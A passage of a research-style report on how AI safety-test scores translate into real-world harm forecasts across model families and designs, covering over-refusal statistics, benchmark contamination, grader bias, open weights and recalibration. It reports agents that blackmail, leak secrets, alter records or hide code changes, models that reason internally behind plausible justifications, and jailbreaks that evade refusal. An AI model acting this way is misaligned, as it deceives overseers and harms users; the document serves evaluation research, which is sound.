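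Counting refusals can also overstate a model's safety, because some models announce a refusal and then do what the user asked.

Abstaining causes a similar problem in tests of social bias. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models from four families. On the ambiguous questions in BBQ, where abstaining is correct, instruction tuning changed more than half of the biased answers to "unknown" in two Gemma models, and about 40% in Llama 3.1 8B. On another test, UnQover, which offers two answers and no way to abstain, models that had looked neutral on BBQ showed a preference. GPT-4o mini, for example, often abstained on BBQ but favoured women on UnQover.

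BBQ can understate the risk of such models, depending on how people use them. Abstaining prevents the harm if users accept "I don't know", but the bias returns if an employer's software makes the model choose between two candidates. Forcing a choice is a useful check, though UnQover also asks different questions, so the lack of an "I don't know" option may not explain the whole change. More abstaining also doesn't always mean less bias. In Llama 3.2 3B, tuning removed mostly answers that went against stereotypes, and the average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 12 to 16 on a scale from −100 to 100.

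For chat models, the best check is to grade refusals and harmful answers separately. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) did this for 21 open models. These are some of its results on OR-Bench, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
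| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a general readiness to refuse is no guide to safety.

Al Hasan and Biswas's data show stable refusal rates within the Qwen family but not within Llama, although they also conclude that refusal behavior is stable within families in general. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful content, five Qwen models refused between 2.6% and 3.4% of harmless prompts, while four Llama models refused between 2.0% and 17.1%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports changes between releases as well. Newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, and a newer Qwen model refused more often. An analyst who corrects for refusals only once per developer could therefore get badly wrong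 results for the next release.

### Training towards the test

A developer may train a model on a test's published items, either deliberately or because the items were in data collected from the web. The developer may also write new training examples in the same style. The model then does better on the test than elsewhere, so a risk forecast based on the test is too low.

In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling its tests for agentic misalignment, which measure whether a model working as an agent does things such as blackmailing someone or leaking secrets. The training reduced misalignment on those tests but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

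To find out whether one developer's scores are inflated, an analyst can compare scores on public items with scores on private ones that no developer has seen. The figures in this invented example are failure rates on two halves of a safety test.

| | Public items | Private items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Developer Q | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |

The private items may be a little harder for all models, which would explain P's ratio. Q's ratio is 2.5 times as large, so a proportional prediction line fitted to P's public scores will under-predict Q's risk by that factor. Comparing the ratios is more informative than looking at either gap alone, because an uneven split of the items affects both developers.

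*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, compares scores on 500 public and 500 private tasks by developer. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 percentage points higher on the public tasks, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open models 3.8. Kimi K2.5 was the only model that did better on the private tasks. The researchers treat these differences as a reason to look further, not as evidence of contamination, because they had few models and unequal numbers from each developer. Some developers' models may simply be better at the kinds of task that happened to be in the public half.

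*GIM* (2026), another capability test, found no sign of contamination. Scores on its public and private items correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model did noticeably better on the public items. Contamination is therefore not inevitable, but developers may have had less reason to train for this test than for a well-known safety benchmark.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filter models, which classify prompts as safe or harmful, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while the gap for one of IBM's filters was only 6.5 points. Young suggests that contamination may be responsible.

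The two sets of prompts differ too much for the gap in scores to show contamination. The new prompts disguise harmful requests as research or business, so they may be harder. The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts. The totals imply that about 500 of its 1,300 prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that let everything through would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, so a 31-point gap can arise without any contamination. A fair comparison needs two sets with the same kinds of prompt in the same proportions.

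AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Developers may use practice material while training their models, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page. The official test uses private prompts. The difference between each developer's practice and official results would be the most direct measure of training towards a safety test, but MLCommons does not seem to have published it.

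Even this comparison would miss a model trained on the style of a test, because private items usually resemble the public ones and the model would do well on both. Only a different kind of test can reveal the problem, as the separate audits did in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's blog also reports that, after progress on the original blackmail tests, some agents in new scenarios still altered records or hid a change to computer code. That doesn't prove the earlier progress was superficial, because the new scenarios test different behaviour.

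Private items can also leak, because a tester who sends them to a commercial model gives its developer a chance to record them. Some developers may keep such records while others don't. Google DeepMind (2026) is trying out a remedy with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to protect privacy. If other developers did the same, they would have less opportunity to train on the items.

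### Prompts and tools

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or extra training. Testers often give every model the same set-up. If that set-up suits one model family better than another, it will bring out less of the second family's ability, and forecasts of that family's dangerous capabilities will be too low.

| | Developer P | Developer Q |
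|---|---|---|
| Common set-up | 50% | 30% |
| Best set-up for each model | 60% | 60% |

A line fitted to P's models would multiply scores from the common set-up by 1.2 to estimate what a determined user could achieve. For Q it would give 36%, but the true figure is 60%. If both developers' models gained by the same factor from a better set-up, the line would be right for both.

Elicitation can greatly affect a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks on a coding benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation METR found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference on certain agent tasks than moving from one model version to another. Apollo Research and the British government's AISI have also raised concerns about the effect of elicitation. These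 results don't show that elicitation matters more for one developer's models than another's. To find out, testers would have to run several developers' models in both a common set-up and the best set-up for each.

The same change of prompt has affected some models' refusals more than others'. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested an instruction that tells a model to name the people affected, trace the consequences and state its uncertainty before it decides. With this instruction, GPT-5.4 nano refused 68% of clearly unsafe prompts, up from 51%, and 23.6% of harmless prompts that merely looked unsafe, up from 13.6%. Anthropic's models and a Grok model showed no significant change on either. If a test included the instruction but real users' prompts did not, GPT-5.4 nano's failure rate on the unsafe prompts would appear to be 32% instead of 49%, while the other models' scores would be about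 right.

Question format and the agent's software can have similar effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that multiple-choice tests may misrepresent real risks. It also examines a scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the results. Across 23 pairs of model and benchmark, the higher a pair's starting score, the worse its change tended to be, with a correlation of −0.41. If this holds in general, the scaffold narrows the differences between models, and a prediction line based on ordinary chat will have the wrong slope. But the change is calculated from the starting score, so chance variation in that score could produce a negative correlation on its own.

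Even when each model gets its best set-up, the results depend on how hard the testers worked to find it. Testers who know P's models well will find better prompts for them. The number of attempts matters too, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that organisations use different numbers of attempts and calls for tests to fix the number in advance. Testers could also spend the same number of hours improving the set-up for each family, and publish the scores from before and after.

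Even with equal effort, outside testers can't match a developer's access to its own models. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Outsiders usually get only the released model, and if it refuses a dangerous task, that counts as a failure to do it. A model family that refuses often will therefore look less capable than it is. Even with these advantages, the developer regards the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve.

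### Graders

Most large evaluations use one model to grade the answers of others. A grader that is lenient with its own family makes that family look safer, but the effect on a forecast depends on which family's models the prediction line was fitted to. Suppose that OpenAI's models and a rival's behave identically and give harmful answers to 20% of test prompts. An OpenAI grader flags all of the rival's harmful answers but only half of those from OpenAI's models, so the rival's models score 20% and OpenAI's score 10%. A proportional line fitted to OpenAI's models would forecast twice the true amount of harm for the rival's models, while a line fitted to the rival's models would forecast half the true amount for OpenAI's.

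The bias can also go unnoticed if the same grader measures the outcome. The grader would find twice as much harm in the rival's real traffic too, so the forecast would appear correct.

The clearest measurement of graders' favouritism towards their own model family comes from comparisons of general answer quality, not safety. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four open families choose between answers from every pair of families. Each grader's family was represented by a different model, so no grader judged its own answers. The figures are the average share of comparisons that a family won, with ties counted as half a win.

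| Family that wrote the answer | Grader from the same family | Graders from other families | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The method compares different graders' scores for the same family's answers. Comparing one grader's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would mix favouritism with differences in answer quality. Measured that way, the Qwen grader had a bias of 16 points and the Yi grader almost none, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Holding the answers constant gives a bias of 7.6 points for both graders.

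Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the same-family effect. The effect may be partly due to graders favouring text that is more predictable to them. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, it shrank by 61%. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the graders' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases, an inconsistency unrelated to family. The researchers averaged the two orders to cancel this out.

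Evidence on safety grading is more mixed. Al Hasan and Biswas graded the same answers with a Llama model and a Qwen model. The two graders' results had a correlation of 0.99 for how often models refused harmless prompts, but only 0.36 for how often models gave harmful answers. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers was 0.11% with the Llama grader and 1.12% with the Qwen grader.

The tenfold difference could reflect favouritism, or the Qwen grader may be stricter with every model. Telling these apart would also require both graders' results for a Qwen model. If the Qwen grader's figure were ten times higher there too, the graders would differ in strictness and neither would favour its own family. Human checks could show which grader is more accurate, but the one in this study is hard to interpret. An author reviewed 50 answers on which the graders supposedly disagreed, and agreed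 with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. Those counts add up to 88, but they could not exceed 50 if the graders had labelled every answer differently.

Two other studies found that the choice of grader made less difference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared models' failure rates under several graders, separately and combined. Its conclusions about which models did better were stable except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader that agreed least with human annotators, graded alone. In the study of how models phrase refusals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed closely on whether a model had complied, with a kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on subtler features, such as whether a response implied that the user should do something better instead (kappa 0.41). Graders from different companies may therefore be interchangeable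 only for simple questions.

Sheahan and Carroll used o3 to regrade the answers behind their WildChat ranking of 15 models from four laboratories. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.971. Only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order, and models moved by about half a place on average.

That agreement is weak evidence against favouritism, because both graders came from OpenAI. If each overlooked the same share of faults in OpenAI's models, the two rankings would still agree. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the grader may be "marking its own homework", since OpenAI's models share policies and safety systems. The close match with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool, makes a very large bias less likely, but a moderate one could change the scores without changing the ranking. Using a grader from each of the four laboratories, and having people grade a sample, would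 test for favouritism much better.

### Filters and open weights

Even a perfect grader can't correct for testing a different system from the one people use. A forecast of harmful replies will be too high if testers leave out the filters that block dangerous requests or replies in the finished product. If testers include the filters, the forecast will be too low for any customers who get the model without them. OpenAI avoided this mismatch in its comparison of WildChat with real traffic by running the same safety systems in both.

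Model families differ in the filters around them. *UniSAFE* found no working safety filters in the open models it tested, whereas the leading commercial models had strong safeguards. A company that builds a product on an open model may add a filter, but the quality would depend on which one it chose. In Young's tests, LlamaGuard filters caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts, while Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of all prompts, including harmless ones. The same open model could therefore cause harm at very different rates in two companies' products.

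Researchers also have to decide how to count a request that a filter blocks. Li and colleagues excluded such cases, which made up 2% of their data, because they were studying how models phrase refusals. An analyst predicting harm in a product should count them as safe outcomes, provided the same filter will be in place after release.

Open weights create a bigger mismatch, because anyone can alter the model after testers have finished with it. Let *u* be the rate of harm in the original model, *v* the rate in altered copies and *w* the share of use that involves altered copies. The overall rate is

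$$(1-w)u + wv.$$

Suppose an open-weight model causes harm in 2 of every 100,000 conversations, and altered copies of it cause harm in 200. If a tenth of all use involves altered copies, the overall rate is about 22 per 100,000, or about 11 times the rate forecast from the original alone. A closed-weight model with the same evaluation score might have no such gap, though some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them.

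People can change a model's safety without meaning to. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model with eight billion parameters on ordinary mathematics problems made it clearly less harmful on one safety benchmark but more harmful on another. Testers who used only one of these benchmarks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the kind of prompt used in the other.

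The best available check is to test altered copies as well as the original, including copies that testers have fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities. The framework that calls for a version that rarely refuses also recommends such fine-tuning for models whose weights the developer will release. These tests can show how harmful an altered copy might be (*v*), but not how much people use such copies (*w*). People run them on their own computers, where even the developer can't see the traffic, so nobody can fit a prediction line for all uses of an open model as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

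## Differences in architecture

Most chat models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on every earlier word when generating the next one. Newer designs change how much of the network runs, how the model stores its input, or the order in which it generates text. A new design may make a model more dangerous without making its safety score worse at predicting harm. A single line that predicts harm from scores fails across designs only if models of the new design cause more or less harm than ordinary models with the same score. Most published studies test only whether a design is less safe. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same score predicts the same amount of harm in real use across designs.

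### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. This lets the model store a lot while running only a small part of itself at a time. Its behaviour depends on which experts are present and which of them run, whereas testers usually treat a score as describing one fixed network.

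*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5's score from 83.2% to 32.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%, but only from 82.4% to 77.2% on a general knowledge test. Results for two other models were similar. If testers had only the reduced version and some customers received the full one, the testers' forecast of hazardous knowledge would be far too low for those customers.

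*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that a few "safety experts" produce most refusals. Such concentration would be worrying because a small change in routing could switch refusals off. The apparent concentration largely disappeared once the researchers counted every expert the router selected for each word. The supposed safety experts were a useful guide to changing refusals in only one of the models.

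A busy service also processes many users' requests together in a batch, while a tester may send them one at a time. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes whether a model refuses. In the first of four studies, a manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were genuine, or about 0.16% of all responses. Across 15 models, automated scoring gave rates from zero to 2.39%. When 55 responses that had changed before were retested, 22 changed again with standard software and none changed with software designed to give the same result regardless of batch. But these were small models, mostly with one to three billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to large mixture-of-experts models, in which batching might also affect the routing.

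Comparisons between released models also provide little evidence about the effect of architecture. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that the safest flagship models in its sample were mixtures of experts, but concludes that the effect of the design "remains unclear". Those models also differed in developer, data and safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes mixture-of-experts models because a common fine-tuning method works differently on them, which would make the results hard to compare. For Meta and Mistral, it therefore tested a less capable model instead of the flagship.

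Two studies of capability address prediction more directly by comparing a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, with its performance on tasks. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), the relation was mostly the same regardless of how small a share of the network ran on each word, but models that used a smaller share did worse on reading comprehension than expected from their loss. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that adding experts kept reducing the loss but eventually worsened performance on mathematics. A single relation between loss and performance can therefore fit mixture-of-experts models well on one task and badly on another. It is unknown whether the same is true of safety scores.

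### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model such as Mamba processes text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, instead of looking back at every earlier word. Hybrid models combine these layers with attention. Both need less computation on long inputs than models that use only attention, but the summary can lose details. Many safety test items are short prompts, so a good score on them may not show whether the model still follows a safety instruction given 50 pages earlier.

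Models differ greatly in how much they forget over long inputs. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* how several models scored on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs. Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model, scored 68% on inputs of about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and 5% at 32,000. Olmo Hybrid, in which three-quarters of the layers keep a fixed-size memory, did better on long inputs than Olmo 3, a transformer with largely the same training. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 77% and Olmo 3 scored 71% when both used the same method of adapting to long inputs. A short safety test might therefore be misleading for Falcon Mamba but no less reliable for the hybrid than for the transformer. However, RULER measures memory, and nobody has shown that models lose track of safety instructions at the same rate.

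State-space models can also fail in ways that a test designed for transformers would not cover. *CLASP* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in these models that pure transformers don't share, including attacks on the running memory. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) calls state-space models' resistance to attack "largely unexplored". If such attacks became common, a test that omitted them would under-predict harm only for state-space and hybrid models.

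There is some evidence that refusal works similarly inside different architectures. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal signal found inside a transformer also controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba after a suitable translation. The effect was weaker in another recurrent model and in part of a hybrid. However, researchers have to read the signal at a different point in the network, so a monitoring tool built for transformers could misjudge a state-space model that is just as safe. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that Mamba's internal representations were less similar to those of four transformers than the transformers' were to one another, but far more similar than chance would produce. Neither study held both data and safety training constant across architectures.

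### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. It may settle the middle of an answer before the beginning, which matters for tests that look for a refusal in the opening words and for filters that read an answer as it appears. Grading the finished text avoids this problem, and *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) takes this approach.

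Diffusion language models can behave quite differently from one another. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Dream-7B refused 33% of them, the most of the three. A single correction for all diffusion models would ignore this difference.

Whether a diffusion model was converted from an ordinary model may matter more than how it generates text. LLaDA's developers trained it as a diffusion model from the start, while others start from an ordinary model's weights. According to *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), converted models inherit their parent's internal safety mechanism, including its weaknesses. *BYOD* (2026), which presents a conversion method, also warns that converted models inherit unsafe behaviour, but reports only how well they perform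 tasks. A converted model's prediction line might therefore be closer to its parent's than to LLaDA's, but no one has published a line for any diffusion model that could test this.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a grader check it for signs of deception. Other models do some or all of their reasoning in internal states that nobody can read directly. Some of these feed an internal state back into the network in place of a written word, and others, called looped models, run the same layers several times for each word. OpenAI's forecasts for dishonesty were somewhat less accurate when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, but the model in that test had still written its reasoning out.

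Ferreira, Aziz and Titov made a better-controlled comparison in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026). They used versions of one small Llama model that answered directly, wrote out their reasoning or reasoned in hidden states. Some prompts included a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer. They counted a model as relying on a hint if adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. They trained every version to rely on hints at a range of rates, then built monitors to detect this reliance from a single response. The figures below are the monitors' scores on question sets they had not trained on, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

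| Version of the model | Maths, from text | Maths, from internal activations | Social questions, from text | Social questions, from internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Hidden reasoning (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Hidden reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, hidden reasoning made the text monitors less accurate, and access to the model's activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. Written reasoning helped because it often revealed that the model had used a hint. On the main mathematics test, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on a hint, and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, such clear contradictions were rare, so written reasoning gave the text monitors no advantage.

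Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was readable. However, an outsider testing a closed model would have only the text and would lose more in mathematics. The experiment covers only one small model and a behaviour the researchers induced. It measures how well a monitor can spot individual cases and does not test forecasts of how often a model will cause harm.

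Readable reasoning can mislead a grader too. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows that researchers can train an ordinary model to work out an answer internally while writing a plausible justification for it.

Looped models raise a different problem, because whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested Ouro models, which their developers trained with four loops, on 260 harmful requests and a set of mathematics problems.

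| Model | Gives harmful help, four loops | Gives harmful help, two loops | Increase | Maths accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 7.9% | 23.6% | 3.0 times | 89% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 3.8% | 20.5% | 5.3 times | 89% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 3.5% | 5.4% | 1.5 times | 98% |

This is the clearest evidence that a model's design can make its safety score less predictive. The weights are identical in both conditions, so differences in data or safety training can't explain the change. A company that halved a model's number of loops and retested only its mathematics would find little wrong. The size of the error also varies across the three models, so no single correction would work for all of them. But the error arises only when the tester and the company use different numbers of loops, so testing the model at every setting customers will get would remove it.

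The shallower models could still recognise harmful requests, but they lost the refusal that normally follows. After a single loop, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal state almost as well as at full depth. Azizi and colleagues largely prevented the loss of refusal in another looped model, Huginn, by giving it safety training at randomly chosen depths. Huginn then gave harmful help at most 4.0% of the time at every depth from one loop to 32, compared with up to 19.4% after standard safety training. The training method therefore affects how misleading a full-depth score is.

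Running more loops can make a model more or less safe. Ouro's developers report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) that safety kept improving beyond the four loops used in training, even as scores on ordinary benchmarks fell. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found that jailbreaks can succeed more often with more loops. Averaged over one to four loops, the smaller and larger Ouro models gave harmful answers to 29% and 30% of plain harmful requests, and to 50% and 66% under attack. The two models thus performed almost equally on plain requests but quite differently under attack. Looping may not be the cause of this difference, because the study didn't compare them with ordinary models of matching sizes.

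"Looped" is also too broad a category. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared models that receive the prompt once with models that receive it again on every loop. Random noise four times as strong as the model's starting state made the first type produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as strong hardly affected the second. The families also differed in training data, so the loop design may not be the only cause. The noise rarely led to harmful answers in either type.

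### An experiment to isolate architecture

Released models usually differ in developer and training as well as architecture. To isolate architecture, researchers would train two designs from scratch on the same text and give both the same safety training. They would need several versions of each design, with different amounts of that training, because a single version can't show how test scores relate to behavior outside the test. They would run the same test on every version, using the settings that real users would get. They would then measure an outcome the test did not include, such as how often each version takes harmful actions during long tasks.

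The researchers could analyse the results with the same regression used to compare families, replacing family with design. If the designs differ only in how safe they are, both should still lie on one line. Measurement error can separate the lines of two groups with different average risk, so the researchers should also adjust the amounts of safety training until both designs cover a similar range of risk.

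The number of versions depends on how widely models scatter around the line. If σ is the standard deviation of that scatter and δ is the gap between parallel lines, both in log units, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires roughly

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent versions of each design. Suppose the scatter matches the typical error in OpenAI's simulation forecasts, a factor of 1.5, which makes σ about 0.26. Detecting a twofold gap would then take about 12 versions of each design, and detecting a gap of 1.5 times would take about 35. Versions made from one base model share its quirks, so some would have to come from separate training runs, which is expensive.

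The best existing pair of large models for comparing architectures is Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues kept the training largely the same and used identical data for the last two stages of post-training. Even so, the final stage raised Olmo 3's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 18.3 points and the hybrid's by 10.0. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply without two software settings, and a tester could easily mistake that drop for an effect of the architecture. The researchers did not evaluate safety, but they name it as future work, and both models are public. A safety comparison would still have only one model of each architecture at each stage of training.

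Converting existing models would take less compute than training new ones. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) turns an ordinary model into a diffusion model while keeping its internal representations close to the original's. The two models would share most of their training, which would make the effect of architecture easier to isolate. But because the converted model stays so close to the original, the comparison could miss differences that would appear in a diffusion model trained from scratch.

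*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether architecture changes the line used to predict one measurement from another. It used more than 6,000 saved versions of models, including Llama transformers and Mamba state-space models, to relate each model's loss on general text to its loss on benchmark questions. The averages below are for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on two collections of web text, and lower values are better.

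| Training data | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

All four models did about equally well on general text. Benchmark loss moved by 0.7 to 0.9 when the training data changed, but by at most 0.16 when the architecture changed. Architecture may still have some effect, since Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on the benchmarks than its text loss would suggest, and did so again at a smaller size. But if safety scores behaved the same way, a regulator should worry more about a rival's training data than about its architecture.

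That assumption is very uncertain, because these small models had no safety training and the outcome was not harm. Still, *aiXamine* (2026) offers some indirect support. It makes the opposite comparison, between models with the same base architecture but different post-training, and identifies post-training as the main influence on how a model balances safety against usefulness. However, this finding concerns how safe the models are, not how well their scores predict harm.

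## Adjusting a forecast for a new family

An outsider who doubts that OpenAI's prediction line fits a rival's models can correct the line instead of discarding it. Medical statisticians call this recalibration, and they do it when they apply a formula for predicting patients' risks at a new hospital. How much the outsider can correct depends on how many of the rival's models have known outcomes.

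### When many models have outcomes

Let *f* be the logarithm of the forecast from the reference line and *y* the logarithm of the real rate. The analyst first corrects only the intercept, then the slope as well:

$$y = A + f, \qquad\text{then}\qquad y = A + Bf.$$

*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* uses the same two steps, with log odds in place of log rates. In the first step, *A* is the family's average error. The forecast for this invented family, with rates per 100,000, needs both steps.

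| Original forecast | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Correcting the intercept doubles every forecast and removes the average error. But the corrected forecast is still only half the real rate for the safest model, and is now twice the real rate for the riskiest.

The same thing happened with a formula for predicting lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, the original formula underestimated patients' odds of inflammation about sixfold. Changing the intercept corrected the average forecast but left the slope wrong, and correcting both gave acceptable forecasts. Neither step improved how the formula ranked patients, because adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number leave the order unchanged.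 Recalibration therefore can't fix a safety evaluation's poor ranking of a family's models.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* recommends measuring how well the existing formula performs in the new setting before changing it. Adjusting the intercept or the overall slope may then be enough. If individual predictors matter more in one setting than in another, the analyst may have to re-estimate each predictor's coefficient. A line based on a single score has nothing left to re-estimate once its intercept and slope have been adjusted, but a forecast that combines separate scores for refusal and truthfulness still has a coefficient for each score.

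The simple steps often bring most of the benefit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* used data from a new location to update a model for early pregnancies. The model's error score fell from 0.286 to 0.278 with new intercepts, to 0.267 with new slopes as well, and to 0.262 after the most extensive revision, which added a predictor. The first two steps achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. A formal procedure for choosing between updates still selected re-estimating every coefficient. However, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that this procedure and full re-estimation never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it, although any regular updating was better than none.

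AI analysts will rarely have enough models even for the second step. If σ is the scatter of models around the line, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE}(B) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (f-\bar f)^2}}.$$

If the scatter is 0.3 log units (a factor of two) and three models have forecasts spaced 0.2 log units apart, the standard error of the slope is about 1.1, so the analyst could not distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of zero. If the analyst corrects only the intercept, the standard error of that correction is 0.17 log units, or a factor of about 1.5. With three similar releases, it is better to correct only the intercept.

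### When only a few models have outcomes

With one or two models, even the average error may be mostly chance. Partial pooling applies only part of the correction, depending on how much families usually differ. If τ is the spread between families, and *n* models from the new family exceed their forecasts by *ē* on average, then

$$\text{correction} = \bar e \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

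In an invented example, τ is 0.4, σ is 0.3, and two models exceed their forecasts by 0.6 on average, a factor of four. The correction is 0.6 × 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.045) = 0.47, so the analyst multiplies the family's forecasts by about 2.9. The next table shows how the correction changes with the number of models if their average error stays at 0.6. The last column gives the 95% range for the family's next model, as a factor above or below the corrected forecast.

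| Models with outcomes | Share of the error applied | Multiply forecasts by | 95% range for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 64% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 90% | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 95% | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The first outcome narrows the range far more than any later one. Even with unlimited data on the family, the range could not fall below a factor of 3.9, because individual models would still scatter around their family's line. A regulator with limited influence over a developer should therefore start by asking for one good measurement from real traffic.

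Partial pooling adjusts the forecast too little when a family really is unusual. If the family's true error is 0.6, its average model will still be about 1.4 times as harmful as the pooled forecast from two models. A cautious regulator might therefore act on the upper end of the range instead of its middle.

### When no models have outcomes

Without outcomes, the analyst has no reason to move the forecast up or down and can only widen the range. The variances of the two sources of error add, so the standard deviation for a single new model is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. The 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 log units either way, which is a factor of about 9.5. A forecast of 12 cases per 100,000, like the one for the rival's model at the start of this report, would have a 95% range of about 1.3 to 115.

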